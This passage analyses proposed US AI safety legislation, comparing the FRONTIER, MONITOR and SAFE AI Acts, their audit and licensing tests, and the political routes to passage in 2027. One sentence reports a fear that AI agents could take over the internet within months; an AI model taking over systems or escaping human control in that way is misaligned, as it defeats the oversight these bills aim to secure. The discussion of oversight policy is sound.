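The revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to outside auditors, so the test they apply matters a lot. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that a company's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could permit enormous gambles. Suppose a company expects its model to save 500,000 lives through better medicine, but there is a 1 percent chance that it will help someone start a pandemic that kills ten million. The expected number of deaths is 100,000, so an auditor who only compared the numbers would approve. The company would also have a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits. If Trahan keeps this test, it may be the bill's biggest weakness.

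#### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, would keep a model off the market until the government approves it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless the government intervenes. A new regulator with too few staff would hold back safe models under the MONITOR Act and let dangerous ones through under the FRONTIER Act. Someone who thinks a single mistake could kill millions should prefer to hold back safe models, while someone who thinks the danger is mostly imaginary should prefer to risk letting dangerous ones through.

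#### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or the resources that went into developing them. It could require a certain level of human oversight too, which in practice would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

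The bill also has the only Republican sponsor. Maloy said it would give companies clear rules and leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A conservative can support the bill for these reasons without worrying about superintelligence.

The drawback is that most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law, which would be July 2028 even if Trump signed it on the first day of the new Congress. In September 2026, Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, well before that date. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but would at first have to use them without the new evaluators and standards.

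### What can pass in 2027

Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted for it. It is easy to imagine four Republican senators supporting a bill, starting with Hawley, but much harder to find eleven who would also defy Trump.

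A safety law therefore probably needs Trump's signature, and he has wanted Congress to set a single national standard that limits state laws. All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats see this as essential, and Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair in November, says he would reject any bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. But keeping those state laws also removes the main thing that might have persuaded Trump and the industry to accept strict federal rules. As states pass tougher laws, safety advocates have even less reason to accept limits on them in exchange for federal rules.

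Democrats will also have to agree among themselves. Their ideas range from standards written by a federal agency to charters like those banks need, according to National Law Review. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. She could give a bill the hearing and vote that Cruz did not, but the 2028 presidential campaign will soon compete for lawmakers' attention.

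Democrats could avoid the 60-vote rule with a budget bill, as Republicans tried to do with the moratorium. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, and Trump could still veto the bill. A better route may be to attach a few safety rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense policy act. The requirement for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI became law this way in 2025. This approach works best for small provisions, because a president may accept a reporting rule to get a defense bill but would probably resist a licensing system.

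Congress can investigate without Trump's signature or 60 Senate votes. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, their committees will be able to subpoena companies that refuse.
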